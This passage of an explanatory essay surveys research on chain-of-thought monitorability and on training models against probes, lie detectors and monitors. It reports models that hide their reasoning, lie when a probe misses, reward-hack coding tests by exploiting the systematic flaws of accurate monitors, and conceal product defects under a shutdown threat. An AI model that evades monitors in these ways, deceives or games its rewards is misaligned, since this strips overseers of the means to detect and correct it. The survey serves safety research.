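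OpenAI attributes the decline to greater capability and denies that direct pressure on the chain of thought caused it. *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that this explanation omits changes in the pretraining data, which may now contain many examples of AI companies monitoring chains of thought. Either way, a policy of not training on the reasoning wouldn't have prevented the decline.

A model that can hide its reasoning won't necessarily do so unprompted. OpenAI says its findings on Astra's evasion come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and it has seen no sign of Astra concealing messages within ordinary-looking text. According to Inc. Russia, the November study also found that models with more control over their reasoning weren't always better at getting past a monitor. And Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6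 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if the flags relied partly on reading Astra's reasoning, some of that drop could come from the decline in monitorability.

The effect on a developer who only uses the detector as a test can be large. Suppose the detector's catch rate in the 100-model example falls from three-quarters to one half. It now flags 20 of the 40 misaligned models, and the other 20 make up a quarter of the 80 that pass. That is the same proportion as after training against the original detector with r at one half, even though no one has trained against a detector in this case.

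Developers could slow this down by spending more on computing power. Inc. Russia notes that a smaller model with a long chain of thought, which takes more computing power, can sometimes match a larger model with a short one and is easier to monitor. OpenAI has said that it will not accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit", but Gizmodo reports in *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* that the company hasn't explained how it would define that limit. OpenAI is also investigating monitors that read activations, which might degrade less. Olah expected models' internal concepts to become clearer as the models became more capable, up to about human level, and only after that to become more alien to people.

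## Training with a model's internals, and when it has worked

Developers who keep a detector out of training avoid teaching the model to evade it, but they also give up a signal that might have improved the model. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in early 2026 that people should study this tradeoff instead of assuming the answer. Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, made a similar case that February in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Both accept that training on a model's internals can teach it to hide things, but they doubt that it always does. A few experiments now show some of the conditions that determine whether this happens.

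### The case for trying it, and the objection

Nanda points out that all training pushes a model towards an imperfect proxy for what its developers want. Developers already penalise bad outputs, and he sees no fundamental reason why they shouldn't train on activations too. Some goals may also be easier to specify in terms of a model's internals. For example, two models can give the same honest answer, even though one does so only because it has worked out that someone is watching. If the reward depends only on the answer, both models get the same reward.

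Nanda also expects gradient descent to take the easiest route. If a model can do well only by fooling the detector, the detector has to withstand every way of fooling it that training can find. But if the model can also do well by being honest, fooling the detector only has to be harder to learn than honesty.

In Goodfire's example, a model trained on sums written in a pirate's voice learns both arithmetic and pirate talk. Deleting the pirate direction from each gradient step eventually fails, because the data still rewards pirate talk and the model learns another way to represent it. OpenAI's penalty on bad thoughts had a similar weakness, because the faulty tests still rewarded cheating. Goodfire wants to work out what each example would teach the model and keep only the wanted lessons, using methods that don't work against what the data rewards. It calls this "not fighting backprop", after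 backpropagation, the calculation that produces the gradients.

Critics call any training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". One writes in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, an online discussion of the company's plans, that such training "trains away your ability to interpret", because the pressure moves into parts of the model that nobody understands. This worry is greatest for activations, because a developer who trains on them has nothing further back to check. After training on outputs, a developer can still check the chain of thought, and after training on the chain of thought, they can still check the activations. Another contributor notes that choosing among the lessons in a gradient is structurally different from penalising bad thoughts, but doesn't know whether the difference matters.

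Goodfire proposes using fast tools for training and keeping slow, thorough ones for testing. It concedes that this works less well if all the tools rely on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts, and that its solutions are hypothetical and would need extensive testing before anyone used them in a frontier training run. Nanda questions how much testing ability there is to lose, since he knows of no lie detector he trusts and thinks it's unsettled whether interpretability is useful for testing at all. That's a fair point, but it would be odd to train a model on a detector that is too unreliable to test it.

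Nanda worries more about training against a probe that is regularly refitted than against a fixed one. The model only has to evade the fixed probe, so developers may be able to fit a new one afterwards. Refitting the probe every hundred steps pushes the model towards having no representations that any probe can read easily.

### How good the detector has to be

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) put a lie detector into training and varied its quality. They built 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question about it, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app's assistant knows that a glitch recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. They trained a probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, using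 5% of the examples, and used the probe to help label the rest. A truthful answer scored 1, a lie the probe caught scored −1, and a lie it missed scored 2. These scores represent human raters who prefer a pleasant lie unless something alerts them to it.

So undetected lying was the best policy by design. But if the probe catches a share v of lies, a lie picked at random earns on average

2(1 − v) − v = 2 − 3v

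which is less than the 1 for telling the truth whenever v is above one third. With a reasonable probe, then, lying pays only for a model that has learned which lies get through.

Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods that differ in how easily a model can learn this. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores given to its own attempts, here by a second network that had learned to predict the labels. In DPO, the model learns from fixed pairs of answers instead of its own attempts. With GRPO, 8% of the final model's answers were lies when the probe caught 95% of lies, but 93% were lies when the probe caught only 57%. The rate rose abruptly as the probe got worse, and was above 85% whenever the probe caught less than about 75% of lies. With DPO, the rate rose gradually and stayed under 25% for realistic catch rates.

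A penalty on drifting from the original model made a difference too. GRPO maximises

J = R − β · D

where R is the reward, D measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, models trained with β below 0.05 gave undetected lies about 90% of the time, and raising β brought the lying down towards zero. With a catch rate of about 90%, β mattered much less. The drift penalty worked because the starting model was honest. A developer who begins with a misaligned model would be anchoring it to its faults.

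That also makes it harder to estimate r, the share of misaligned thinking that training removes rather than hides. These models weren't lying before the training, so the experiment measures how much dishonesty the training introduced. If 93% is roughly what these rewards produce when the probe is weak, the strong probe prevented about nine-tenths of the lying. Zhou and Tao's best run did about as well, but in their experiment the random seed could decide the outcome, whereas here it depended largely on things a developer can choose or measure.

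The probe could still partly distinguish lies from honest answers, even in the model that lied 93% of the time. Many of that model's answers scored much higher on the probe than honest answers did, but stayed under the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught them, but also flagged more honest answers.

A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that the developer has to know the probe's catch rate. Cundy and Gleave knew it because they had a truthful and a deceptive answer for every question. For a misaligned thought that nobody put there deliberately, a developer might not be able to tell whether a probe catches 95% of cases or 57%, and in these results that difference separated a mostly honest model from one that lied nearly all the time.

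It is also unclear what happens at larger scale. Cundy and Gleave found that probes separate lies from truth better on larger models, but they expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected. When they used a more powerful network to predict the rewards, the trained models generally lied more at the same catch rate. They also note that developers of reasoning models are using smaller and smaller drift penalties.

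Even a high catch rate may not be enough. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained models on coding problems and found that they could learn to evade highly accurate monitors, both probes and language models acting as judges, by exploiting systematic flaws. This makes sense, because a model can learn to exploit a monitor that always misses the same 5% of cheating, but not one that misses a random 5%. Monitors that revealed more information during training suppressed cheating better, but models also evaded them more often.

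Including easier problems in the training could reduce the cheating, which fits the earlier calculation that hidden cheating earns more reward because honest attempts so often fail. Wong and colleagues then used these findings to build better monitors for two other tasks, medical chat and writing biographies, and some of their interventions returned cheating to its level before training. An earlier abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* made the stronger claim that cheating fell from 70–100% to 0%.

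### Leaving the model less to evade

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes Goodfire's attempt to get a training signal from a model's activations without teaching the model to disguise them. The researchers wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, to make fewer false claims in long answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked claims by searching the web, and the researchers trained probes to predict its verdicts. When a probe flagged a claim, they asked Gemma to keep it, retract it or correct it. Other probes scored the retraction or correction, and the researchers used that score, along with ratings for clarity and relevance, to train Gemma with reinforcement learning.

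During training, Prasad and colleagues ran the model's text through a frozen copy of the original Gemma and applied the scoring probes to the copy's activations. Changes to the activations of the model in training therefore affected its score only if they changed the text it wrote.

The main result was a 58% fall in false claims, but most of this depended on running the probes alongside the model. Without the probes, the trained model made 10% fewer false claims. Putting its corrections into the answer as it was being written accounted for another 35 points, by making the rest of the answer more accurate, and the corrections themselves accounted for the remaining 13. The model made almost as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so the improvement didn't come from vaguer answers.

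The trained model showed little sign of having learned to fool the probes. Prasad and colleagues used the scoring probes to pick the best of 32 attempts at a correction, first with the frozen copy's activations and then with the trained model's own. Gemini rated the two sets of picks about equally good. The researchers think that in this case learning the behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe, but they acknowledge that further training might change this.

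Most of the false claims were neither removed nor hidden by training. Probes for false claims, which weren't used in the reward, still detected 61% of them in the trained model's ordinary answers. The 10% fall alone would put r at about 0.1, which looks poor, but r counts every false claim that training doesn't remove as hidden.

Freezing the copy can't fully explain this, because Cundy and Gleave's probe also read only the original model's activations, and when the probe was weak, their models still learned to lie in ways it missed. It probably mattered more that nothing in Goodfire's reward favoured false claims as such, whereas Cundy and Gleave rewarded an undetected lie twice as much as the truth.

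The low cost of such methods will tempt developers to use them despite the criticism. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 to compute rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that using Gemini to check the same material would have cost about $344,000.

In concept ablation fine-tuning, a method that Nanda and others published in 2025, researchers find the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to an unwanted concept and delete it while they fine-tune the model. With that direction gone, using the concept can't lower the model's loss, so gradient descent doesn't favor it. The method doesn't score the model's thoughts, so it doesn't reward the model for making them look harmless. Nanda says it seems to work somewhat. However, researchers have to know which concept to remove, and the model might still learn the same thing through a direction that they haven't deleted.

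*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a simpler way to influence how a model represents its task. It adds a drift penalty that applies only while the model reads the prompt, and leaves the model free to change its response. On three tasks where ordinary training produced cheating rates of up to 100%, the penalty kept cheating under 3%, with no loss of accuracy. Where ordinary training gave 100%, r would be above 0.97. The method has no detector for the model to evade.

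The objection about knowing the truth also applies to Goodfire's work. Goodfire trained its probes using a model that could look up whether a claim was correct, but there is nowhere to look up whether an AI is planning to deceive its developers. A developer could train a probe on planted examples of such planning, but would have to assume that real cases resemble the planted ones.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

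When Anwar and colleagues rewarded reasoning for making the output easier to predict, in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, they left misbehaviour out of the reward altogether and needed no labels. For a prompt x, the model writes several attempts, each with its own reasoning z and output o. Leaving out some refinements, the reasoning in each attempt earns

(1/|o|) · log [ p(o | x, z) / average of p(o | x, zₖ) ]

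where |o| is the length of the output and the average runs over the reasoning in all the attempts. Suppose there are eight attempts, and one output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning but 0.1 after each of the other seven. The average is about 0.19, the ratio is about 4.3, and the reasoning earns a good reward. If the model instead writes that it will solve the problem properly and then cheats, its output may be just as likely after any of the eight pieces of reasoning. The ratio is then 1 and the reward is 0.

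A model could exploit this by developing a private code, in which some harmless phrase reliably comes before cheating. The limit on how far the link between reasoning and output can shift should make a new code hard to learn, but it would also make it harder to train away any code the model already had.

They point out that reasoning can become more informative in two ways. The model can keep misbehaving but admit it in its reasoning, which they call revelation, or it can change both its reasoning and its behaviour, which they call replacement. Only replacement raises r. Revelation leaves the misaligned thinking in place but makes it easier to detect.

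Both happened in the model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide it. The fall in its cheating makes r about 0.69. Undetected cheating fell further, from about 85% of attempts to about 17%, because the monitor also caught more of the cheating that remained. Correct solutions rose from 11% to 49%. Anwar and colleagues gave each version of the model the other's reasoning and found that most of this gain came from the new reasoning. The old model also wrote correct code when given that reasoning, so it already had the ability to solve the problems honestly.

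Their customer-support experiment used a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the result isn't limited to tiny models. They trained it on invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects, then told it about a monitor and threatened to shut it down if the monitor caught it planning to conceal them. The model denied defects in 55.6% of the relevant cases, and a monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. After they trained it for informative reasoning, it denied defects in 24.5% of cases, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials. r was therefore about 0.56, and undetected denials fell from about 34% of cases to under 2%.

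Removing the limit on the link between reasoning and output ended the denials. On the programming tests, removing it cut cheating to 10.7% on average, but the monitor then flagged 20.1% of the attempts that weren't cheating, up from 3.9% with the limit.

On three sets of harmful requests, Anwar and colleagues found that training a 7-billion-parameter model this way also made probes on its activations better at predicting whether its answer would be unsafe. So the training didn't use up the remaining tests in this case, though critics feared it would. On one of the three sets, SORRY-Bench, the probe's accuracy rose from 68.5% to 73.6% while the share of unsafe answers hardly changed, so the improvement didn't come just from the model behaving better.

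Rewards based on a monitor may sometimes help too. Anwar and colleagues note that earlier attempts to reward a model for making a monitor's judgements accurate, rather than for winning the monitor's approval, brought only limited and inconsistent gains. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) reports that three training methods, one of which used monitor-based rewards, generally made reasoning easier to monitor. The gains varied in size between models and monitors, and the paper's two measures sometimes gave conflicting results on individual tasks.

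Yudkowsky could accept all of these results and still hold to claim C, that a repair made in a weak system breaks in a stronger one. In the programming experiment, the training worked by moving the model towards honest solutions it could already produce. A much more capable model might have far more ways to cheat on tasks it cannot solve honestly. Anwar and colleagues list stronger agents, naturally occurring failures, further training and renewed pressure to evade monitors as future work, so claim C remains untested.
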